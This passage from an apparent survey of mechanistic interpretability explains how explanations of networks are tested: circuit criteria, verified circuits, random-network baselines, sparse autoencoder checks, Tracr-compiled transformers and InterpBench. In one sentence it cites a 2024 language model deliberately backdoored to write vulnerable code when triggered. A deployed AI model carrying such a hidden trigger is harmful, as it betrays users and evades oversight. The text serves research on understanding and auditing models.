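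Minimality requires every component in the circuit to contribute. Redundancy complicates this test too. If A and B are redundant, removing A alone makes no difference, so A might seem superfluous. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a component as necessary if removing it makes a difference once some other set of components has been removed. A meets this criterion because removing it makes a difference once B is gone.

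GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads took over much of the copying. They concluded that the three criteria supported their explanation but exposed gaps in it.

Later work found more components missing from the IOI circuit, such as the MLP layers that Gao mentioned. The measurements are also less reliable than they first appeared, because Wang and colleagues replaced the components outside the circuit with average activations, which can distort the computation in later layers. The circuit's faithfulness score therefore depends partly on the replacement values. The worse of two circuits can even get the higher score. The IOI circuit is still useful for explaining how several heads work together, but it covers only part of how GPT-2 small chooses the name.

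### Circuits with proofs

Most searches for circuits check faithfulness on a limited number of inputs, and small changes to those inputs might break the agreement. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs. They begin with a few images and consider every image that differs from one of them by at most ε in each pixel. For an image classifier, the circuit's score for the correct class must stay close to the full network's:

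|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in this range

To prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's, the method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then checks that the difference between the two outputs stays within a set bound. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, accepting a removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

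Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary search that checked only the three images chosen for each circuit. They then used the verifier to count how many circuits from that search met the bound over the whole range.

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that met the bound | Average time, ordinary search | Average time, search with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
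| Everyday objects and animals | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits from the search with proofs met the bound, as the method requires. They were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits, with an average of 15.8 neurons against 12.6 for handwritten digits. Most of the ordinary circuits had therefore left out something the network needs for images almost identical to the ones tested.

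A second guarantee covers the replacement values in an ablation. For fixed images, the circuit must stay close to the network whatever values the removed components take, as long as some image in the range could produce those values. Circuits found with zero ablation met this standard in 38.0% to 58.0% of cases, depending on the task, and those found with mean ablation in 33.3% to 63.3%. A circuit that works when the replacement value is zero or the mean will therefore often fail with another plausible value.

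The paper also makes the idea of minimality more precise, using a toy network with inputs x and y, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six parts are 1. One part holds y, two hold x, two hold "x or y but not both", and one always holds 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals y.

- The part that holds y is a faithful circuit on its own, and no circuit can be smaller.
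- A part that holds x and a part that holds "x or y but not both" together also give y. Neither can go, but this circuit is twice as large.
- The part that holds y and both parts that hold x give y as well. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, yet removing both copies of x leaves it correct.

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at the third circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also show that circuits have this property under three conditions. The circuit must meet both guarantees, the range of replacement values must include the range of inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in that range must be one that a single input could produce. The last condition is hard to meet because each input determines all of a network's activations together. A search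 that avoids the third circuit may still return the second, which computes y differently from the first.

These are the strongest guarantees described here, but they apply to very small models. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve. The proofs also establish only that a set of neurons or filters is enough to reproduce the output on inputs close to a few images. Someone still has to work out what those components compute.

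### What a passing explanation can still get wrong

Explanations of large models can rarely be proved or achieve perfect scores, so researchers have to decide how close an approximation must be. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues break this decision into three choices: how to compare the outputs, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts each prediction as right or wrong and takes the average. Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed taking the largest error instead.

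In the addition example, an IIA of 90% might mean that the hypothesis fails occasionally on all kinds of input, or that it always fails when c is 0 and never otherwise. In the second case, the network has a separate procedure for one kind of input, which the explanation has missed. Geiger and colleagues say that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs and a looser one for others.

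Even a perfect score covers only the variables the hypothesis names and the inputs researchers tried. Showing that N stores a + b does not explain how the network computes that sum. Tests with single digits do not show what the network does with larger numbers, which it may handle differently.

Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues found in very small networks. To find out how often a passing explanation is correct, researchers need networks whose procedures they already know.

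## What makes a mechanism known

Researchers often use "ground truth" to mean the answer they check an explanation against. The phrase covers at least five different things, which differ in how much they reveal about a network's internals and in the reasons for trusting them.

| "Ground truth" | What is known | What guarantees it | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | The right output for each input | The person who chose the rule, plus a check that the network follows it | Wrong predictions of the output |
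| Compiled program | Every step and its location | The compiler, if it has no bugs | Wrong steps, wrong locations, missing or surplus components |
| Mechanism imposed by training | Every step and its location | Interventions on the trained network | The same errors, on inputs like those tested |
| Planted behaviour | What triggers the behaviour | The people who planted it, plus a check of the outputs | A missed or wrong trigger |
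| Published circuit | Which components seemed to matter | Nobody; it rests on the published evidence | None for certain, since the published circuit may itself be wrong |

Different procedures can follow the same rule, so knowing the rule isn't enough to identify which procedure a network runs. For example, a network that sorts lists of numbers with no repeats should turn 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30. It might count how many numbers are smaller than each one and use that count to place it, or it might repeatedly swap neighbours that are in the wrong order.

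A compiled model's procedure is known because it is part of the design. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiled the counting method into a transformer, so explaining that transformer's sorting as swapping neighbours is wrong, even though the explanation predicts every output. The procedure is guaranteed only for the weights that the compiler produced. After further training to compress it, the model still sorted almost perfectly but encoded the positions differently.

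If gradient descent sets the weights, tests are needed to show that the network follows the intended mechanism. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow designed mechanisms until they passed every interchange intervention on a separate set of inputs. Swapping the activations of components outside the circuit also had to leave the output unchanged. Those components may still affect the output on inputs that weren't tested.

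Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know much less about its mechanism. The developers of the 2024 backdoored language model could reject an explanation that blamed, say, the programming language for the vulnerable code, but they had not designed the steps between trigger and effect. Lindner and colleagues see a similar limit in earlier tests of image classifiers, where researchers planted a correlation between an image's background and its label and so knew how to interpret only part of the model.

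Published circuits are hypotheses, even when the evidence for them is good. For example, the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is missing some MLP layers, so if a new method correctly includes one, a comparison with that circuit will count it as an error. Gupta and colleagues, who call such human-made reference circuits "possibly unreliable", trained a small transformer to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit, so that the circuit is a known mechanism in that model.

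### What determinism adds

A mechanism is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same value at every step. In the counting procedure, the list 30, 10, 20 always gives the counts 2, 0 and 1. If someone claims that a component holds how many numbers are larger than each one, the counts should be 0, 2 and 1, so this one list refutes the claim.

Each intervention also has a single right outcome. For the list 10, 30, 20, the counts are 0, 2 and 1. If researchers copy these counts into a run on 30, 10, 20, the procedure has to put 30 first, 10 last and 20 in the middle, which gives 30, 20, 10. If the network outputs anything else, the claim about where it stores the counts is wrong.

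Determinism also lets the compiler list in advance the values a program can compute, because the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, one of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". With two possible tokens and at most three positions, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

Suppose instead that a mechanism draws a random number on every run and answers "Mary" 70% of the time and "John" 30% of the time. An explanation that puts the chance of "Mary" at 60% is wrong, but no single answer can show this, because a single answer can refute only an explanation that makes it impossible. In 100 runs, "Mary" will usually come up 61 to 79 times, which overlaps with the 50 to 70 times expected under the wrong explanation. Researchers would need many more runs to tell the two apart, and they would still be comparing distributions. If they can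 record the random number, they can avoid this problem by treating it as one more input to a deterministic mechanism.

In a language model, the randomness usually comes from the surrounding software, which picks the next token. The forward pass, the computation from text to logits, is deterministic apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. GPT-2 small is as deterministic as a compiled model, so researchers can run it twice on the same sentence and read the same number from the same neuron, but nobody knows its mechanism.

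Models like GPT-2 small lack a specification of their intermediate steps. The designer of the sorting model decided which activations hold the counts, so a researcher who thinks those activations hold something else is mistaken. A failed prediction can still refute an explanation of GPT-2 small, but if all the predictions come true, researchers have no list of steps to compare with their own.

### The microprocessor study

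Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested their field's standard methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games, and it gave the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

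Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. They knew in advance what a good explanation would contain, because computer science students learn how processors work. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

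In the lesion analysis, which corresponds to ablation, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. It made no difference for the rest, a little under half.

The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. The measurements correctly showed that some of the 186 are each necessary for *Donkey Kong* to run, but it would be an easy mistake to infer that their job is to run that game. The error is detectable because the chip's design is known.

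For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched from off to on, as neuroscientists count a neuron's spikes, and compared this rate with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness. None of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They think the transistors were probably responding to differences between stages of the game. Probes on neural networks can mislead in the same way.

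The other analyses also found patterns that explained little:

- Grouping transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (both hold numbers the processor is working on). In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
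- A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real variables, but knowing them does not explain how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods fell well short of a satisfying understanding, and that more data alone would not have helped. Biologists have since drawn a similar lesson about studying gene regulation. *A dynamical perspective* describes the chip as a system with a "complex but perfect ground truth". Jonas and Kording compared the results with the textbook account but did not score them, so the study doesn't measure how far each method fell short.

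They also discuss how a brain differs from a chip. Neurons are analogue, noisy and slow, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel in huge numbers. Healthy areas of a brain can sometimes take over from damaged ones. Evolution shaped the brain, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. A method could therefore fail on the chip and still work on a brain.

Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. It is small and deterministic, it has one type of transistor, and researchers can run any experiment on it. This is a good reply to the complaint that the test was too hard, but a weaker one to the complaint that the methods were made for a different kind of system. Jonas and Kording concede, for example, that tuning curves may make more sense in the brain because its areas are more specialised,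 though they suspect some of this specialisation is an illusion.

The choice of behaviours also put the methods at a disadvantage, because running a game involves many kinds of computation at once. Jonas and Kording believe the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can instead choose narrow tasks such as IOI. They can also use interchange interventions, which test a specific claim about a component, whereas forcing a transistor to stay on only shows that something depends on that transistor.

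### Networks with random weights

The chip showed that methods can miss a mechanism that exists. Researchers can test whether a method also reports mechanisms that don't exist by applying it to a network with random weights. Such a network still computes something, but it has no learned mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names false findings in interpretability after a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many it ran. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false alarms.

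The paper produces a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests is enough to deal with the correlations, but probes can be harder because their success may be real. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with a word like "awful".

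The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random versions of itself, where earlier work often compared it with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to all of them and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The random networks need no training, so the test takes little compute.

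Three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks, show how much it matters to compare trained networks with random ones. In the first, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the result doesn't prove that BERT's layers add nothing.

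When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers contain grammatical information, but much of it is available from the words themselves and remains after random layers process them. A probe can find this information even if the model has not computed it.

The last experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random versions kept the trained embeddings, which accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had run. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while trained layers raised it slightly. This clear gap at the final layers is good evidence that training taught them something about location.

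### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes look for a property that researchers have chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to discover a model's features by themselves, which makes it more worrying if they find equally convincing ones in a random model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

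- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it, then tried to use the description to identify which tokens in other examples activated the latent. Heap and colleagues tested 100 latents per SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

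Latents from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The usual score did not reflect this difference because it measures how well a description fits a latent, not how interesting the latent is.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. They suggest that an SAE's account of a random network may be correct, because such a network could pass on structure already present in the text. They tested only one family of models, and two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues separated trained from random one-layer transformers by the same kind of score, which fits the wider gap in small models. Karvonen and colleagues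 extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language, where meaningful concepts tend to be rare and so suit a method that looks for rarely active features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds each latent's direction. In one version, they kept the decoder's random directions fixed throughout training, and in another they did the same with a random encoder. In a third, the decoder's random directions could change during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

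The version with adjustable directions scored 0.88 for interpretability on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It also did at least as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

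Their results for the stricter versions cast less doubt on the scores. With fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The adjustable directions could also change more than "slightly" suggests, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows 36% of a direction's squared length to point elsewhere (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The scores therefore reflect some of what an SAE learns.

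Korznikov and colleagues got a clearer result from a test with a known answer. They created artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Without the list of true directions, the researchers could have mistaken the 71% for a success.

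### What a random network cannot catch

Circuit searches and tests of causal abstraction can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper argues that many of the improvements in method that researchers may hope will end such errors, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical controls, which the field has introduced one at a time.

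The paper still calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. The comparison can show that a finding depends on training, but not that an explanation describes the right steps. A random GPT-2 small can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, so an explanation that confused two of the trained model's steps might still do much better than anything found in the random one. Researchers need a network whose steps someone has specified to catch that mistake.

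## How networks with a known mechanism are built

Researchers can build a network with a known mechanism by writing a program and calculating weights that carry it out, or by training a network under a loss that rises whenever its internal steps depart from a design. Calculating the weights makes the mechanism more certain, while training produces networks more like ordinary ones.

### A programming language for transformers

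RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) contains only operations that a transformer can carry out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) to help people work out which tasks a transformer can do and how many layers and heads each task requires.

Every variable in RASP holds one value for each position in the text. A program starts with two variables: `tokens`, which holds the text, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For "hello", these are h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Three operations build further variables:

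- An elementwise operation calculates a value from other values at the same position. For example, 3 × `indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. MLP layers can do this, since they also work on one position at a time.
- Select compares positions in pairs and marks every pair that meets a condition, such as "both hold the same token". The result corresponds to an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages a variable over the positions that select has marked, as an attention head averages values.

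To reverse the word "hey", a RASP program can select, for each position, the position equally far from the other end of the word. The aggregate operation then averages the tokens at the selected positions. Each average covers only one token, so the result is "yeh". RASP can also count how many positions are selected for each position. If the program selects positions with the same token, the counts for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

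RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. RASP can still express sorting, counting and checking that brackets balance. But the programmer has to know an algorithm for the task, and Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

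### From program to weights

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, turns a RASP program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows from the variables that the operation reads.
2. It lists the values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each select with its aggregate becomes an attention block.
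4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every block comes after those it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and connects the blocks.
6. It converts the result into weight matrices for a standard transformer, but one without the usual rescaling steps.

The list in step 2 is always finite, since the program is deterministic and the vocabulary and text length are limited. Tracr builds the list by working through the graph with simple rules, rather than running the program on every possible input. The list includes every value that occurs, but may also include some that never do.

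Tracr needs this list because it stores most variables as one-hot vectors. A variable with five possible values gets five dimensions, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others. An MLP block can then work as a lookup table with one entry per value. When a head has to average numbers, Tracr can instead store each number directly in a single dimension.

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so if two blocks wrote to the same dimension, later blocks would receive only the sum of their contributions. Tracr therefore gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to those of all other variables, and reserves it in every layer. This also lets researchers overwrite one variable without changing the others.

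The drawback of Tracr is the size of its lookup tables. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes an attempt to use Tracr to compile a solver for logic problems. When an operation reads two one-hot variables, the table needs an entry for every pair of values, so two variables that can each hold any of 100 positions need 10,000 entries. The researchers wrote their own tool instead.

Tracr also has to handle the case where select marks no positions, because a real attention head's weights always add up to one. It does this by putting a start token before every input. Selected positions get a score of 1, the start token 1/2 and all other positions 0, and Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax. The start token then gets about 2 × 10⁻²² times as much weight as a selected position. If no position is selected, the start token has the highest score and gets almost all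 the weight.

Counting also uses the start token. The head always attends to this token as well as to the selected positions, and reads a 1 from it and a 0 from everything else. With w selected positions, the average is 1/(1 + w), and an MLP block recovers w from this value. For each "l" in "hello", the head selects two positions and outputs 1/3, so the count is 3 − 1 = 2.

Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. RASP lets programmers join two selects with "or", but adding their scores would give 2 to positions that meet both conditions and 1 to those that meet only one. After multiplication by 100, the softmax would give nearly all the weight to the positions that meet both. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with variables in separate subspaces, a single head can implement "or" only in very limited cases. Programmers can avoid this limit by first combining variables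 into pairs, which takes many more dimensions.

### One program, worked by hand

Lindner and colleagues' main example is `frac_prevs`, which calculates at each position what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, because the condition is ≤ rather than <. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

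| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| `is_x` after setting it to 1 at "a" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output after this change | 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the positions and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP layer calculates `is_x`, and the second attention layer calculates the output. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, but are included because the architecture always alternates between attention and MLP layers. The start token has almost no influence here, since every position selects at least itself.

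The last two rows of the table show an intervention. Suppose researchers set `is_x` to 1 at the position of "a" after the first MLP layer runs. The second attention layer still averages over the same positions, so the output must change to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. If they instead change the token from "a" to "x" at this point, the output stays at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, because no later step reads the tokens. Someone who thought the head counted "x" tokens directly would expect both changes to have the same effect.

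The program also predicts less obvious results. Suppose researchers change the last position's index from 3 to 1 before the second attention layer. Heads in this model can attend to later positions, so position 1 now selects positions 0, 1 and 3, and its output is 2/3. Position 2 selects all four positions and outputs 1/2. The last position selects the same three as position 1 and also outputs 2/3. The full output is 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/3. These predictions are exact apart from tiny errors from the softmax.

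This certainty applies when an intervention gives a variable a value that the program allows. Mean ablation often produces values that the program doesn't allow. For example, the average of several one-hot vectors might be half "position 1" and half "position 2". The network still produces an output, but the program doesn't define what that output should be, so there is no prediction to compare it with.

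Compilation can also produce two networks with the same behaviour but different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One uses a single rule for the pair, while the other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b", then combines the results. The compiled models agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters, and the programs specify how the models' mechanisms differ.

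### TracrBench and newer compilers

Testing an interpretability method requires many models, but RASP programs are slow to write by hand. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled weights. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. Some of the compiled models have 2.7 million parameters.

Because a compiler can make mistakes, Thurnherr and Scheurer tested the compiled transformers as well as the programs. They compared each program with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, used Tracr's own validator to filter out programs that Tracr converts incorrectly, and ran the same 1,000 inputs through the compiled transformer. These checks would catch most errors that affect the output, but not a faulty intermediate step that left the output correct. The evidence for the intermediate steps therefore still comes from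 the way Tracr works.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models would write the programs. With 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo solved only 57 of 101 tasks in RASP, compared with 96% in Python. People wrote the remaining programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because the compiled weights are so unlike those of trained models.

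Other compilers remove some of RASP's limits. *ALTA* (2024) presents a language with loops and a compiler that can turn its programs into Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, describes such work as an emerging field called neural compilation.

Some researchers now put a designed mechanism inside an existing model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes how to train a pretrained language model, layer by layer, to reproduce the internal values of a Tracr model. Because gradient descent does the copying, researchers have to test whether the language model learned the algorithm correctly. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) avoids this step by calculating the weights of the added circuit directly. That requires a different compiler, because Tracr's method assumes that nothing rescales the residual stream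 and that MLP layers can add constants. Many modern models break both assumptions. Rescaling would be especially harmful to a model like `frac_prevs`, where the size of a number is the answer. Even with a perfect compiler, only the added circuit has a known mechanism.

Language models can also write weights without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading models received a game's description and source code, decided what each hidden unit should calculate, and set the weights of a network to play the game. One network used 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) applies a similar approach to transformers, starting from explanations in words and then writing and testing the weights. These methods could produce many more test cases than people can write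 by hand. But the weights may not carry out the design described in a language model's notes, so the mechanism needs testing before it counts as known.

### Training a network to follow a procedure

Researchers can also specify the steps and use gradient descent to find the weights. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training a transformer to match both the outputs and the attention patterns of a RASP program. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns looked much like the program's. However, two networks with the same attention patterns can copy different values or process them differently in their MLP layers.

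*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which constrains the values a network computes internally. The goal was to make networks generalise better by having them follow a sensible procedure, rather than to build test cases for interpretability. In one task, the network saw four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it had to read. IIT trained it to follow a procedure that first identifies all four digits and then uses the top-left one to pick the answer.

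IIT begins by assigning each variable S in the procedure to a component N of the network. Training then runs interchange interventions on pairs of a base input x and a source input x′, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

L(IIT) = Σ Loss(procedure(x; S ← S(x′)), network(x; N ← N(x′)))

The sum runs over pairs of inputs. Gradients through the source run push N towards storing the right value, and gradients through the base run push the later layers towards using it correctly. If the loss is zero for every pair, the network passes every interchange intervention on that variable.

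A small example shows why correct outputs alone are not enough. A network with two hidden units should answer "yes" only if both inputs, p and q, are 1. The first unit holds 0.45p + 0.05q, the second holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network answers "yes" if their sum is more than 1. It is right for all four input pairs, since the sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise.

In the design, the first unit stores p and the second stores q. If the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 0, replacing the first unit's value with its value from the source should make the network answer "yes", because it now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base. But the units hold 0.45 and 0.5, so the total is only 0.95 and the answer is "no". The network fails 6 of the 32 possible interventions on its two units, which is an IIA of 81.25%. A single training step on a pair like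 this one raised the IIA to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

### Components outside the circuit

IIT only swaps components that the design mentions, so other components can take part in the computation without penalty. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should calculate 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The network could go wrong if the circuit's node held 3x + 2, the other two held x and −x, and the network added all three.

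The output is always correct because x and −x cancel. Swapping the circuit's node also gives the right result. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the node holds 14 after the swap, and the network outputs 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the design requires. But swapping the node that holds x changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when it should stay at 5. The network passes every test in IIT even though two nodes outside the circuit affect its output.

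Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. During training, it also swaps components outside the circuit, and requires the output to stay correct for the base:

L(strict) = Σ Loss(y(x), network(x; M ← M(x′)))

Here M is a component outside the circuit, and y(x) is the correct output for x. A third loss penalises wrong outputs when nothing has been swapped. In the example, the strictness loss would penalise the change from 5 to 8, and gradient descent would reduce the effect of the two extra nodes towards zero.

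The losses can conflict. When Gupta and colleagues varied the weight of the strictness loss in four tasks, a low weight let more components outside the circuit affect the output, while a high weight made the circuit less accurate. Results also varied between random starting points, much more for some tasks than for others.

### How InterpBench was made

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. The designs for 85 of them come from models that Tracr compiled from RASP programs. GPT-4 helped write 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include classifying tokens as rare or common, removing repeated tokens and detecting spam by its keywords. The remaining model follows the simplified IOI circuit.

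Each trained transformer has as many layers as its design but usually more attention heads, up to four per layer. The researchers assigned each head in the design to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, which left other heads outside the circuit. They trained each model on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

The targets were 100% IIA and 100% strict IIA on separate inputs. Strict IIA is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The models for the 16 main Tracr tasks met both targets, but many of the 69 models that Gupta and colleagues added later fell slightly short. One that counts how often each token occurs had an IIA of 99.92% and a strict IIA of 99.62%.

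*MIB* (2025), another benchmark for interpretability methods, describes InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple because people had to design the circuits by hand. Many of InterpBench's later tasks only apply one function to each number, such as squaring it. Tracr can implement that with a single MLP block, so there is hardly any circuit to find.

Adding more models is also hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that strict training, applied to 30 more candidates from TracrBench, produced only eight usable models. Of the rest, 21 were rejected because the trained model did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one because its program took too long to compile. A program that compiles easily can therefore be very hard to train a network to implement by gradient descent.

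### How well the trained mechanisms are known

Gupta and colleagues checked the finished models by replacing each component's activation with its activation from another input and recording how often the output was no longer correct for the original input. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted a difference of 0.05 or more as a change. In most models, swapping a component in the circuit changed every output, and swapping one outside it changed none or almost none. Models trained with ordinary IIT did much worse, because many components outside the circuit clearly affected the output.

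The same test gives very different results for the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, an ordinary model. Swapping a component of the circuit changed the answer in only 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which is not in the published circuit but changed 99.9% of the answers when swapped.

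Strict training uses swaps, so a test that also uses swaps is not fully independent of the training. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. They also ablated all the components outside the circuit at once, which is the usual test of faithfulness.

| Task | Largest effect of one outside component: swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy with all outside components mean-ablated |
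|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Copying the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Counting words by length | 0% | 0% | 11% | 96.7% |
| Spotting spam | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

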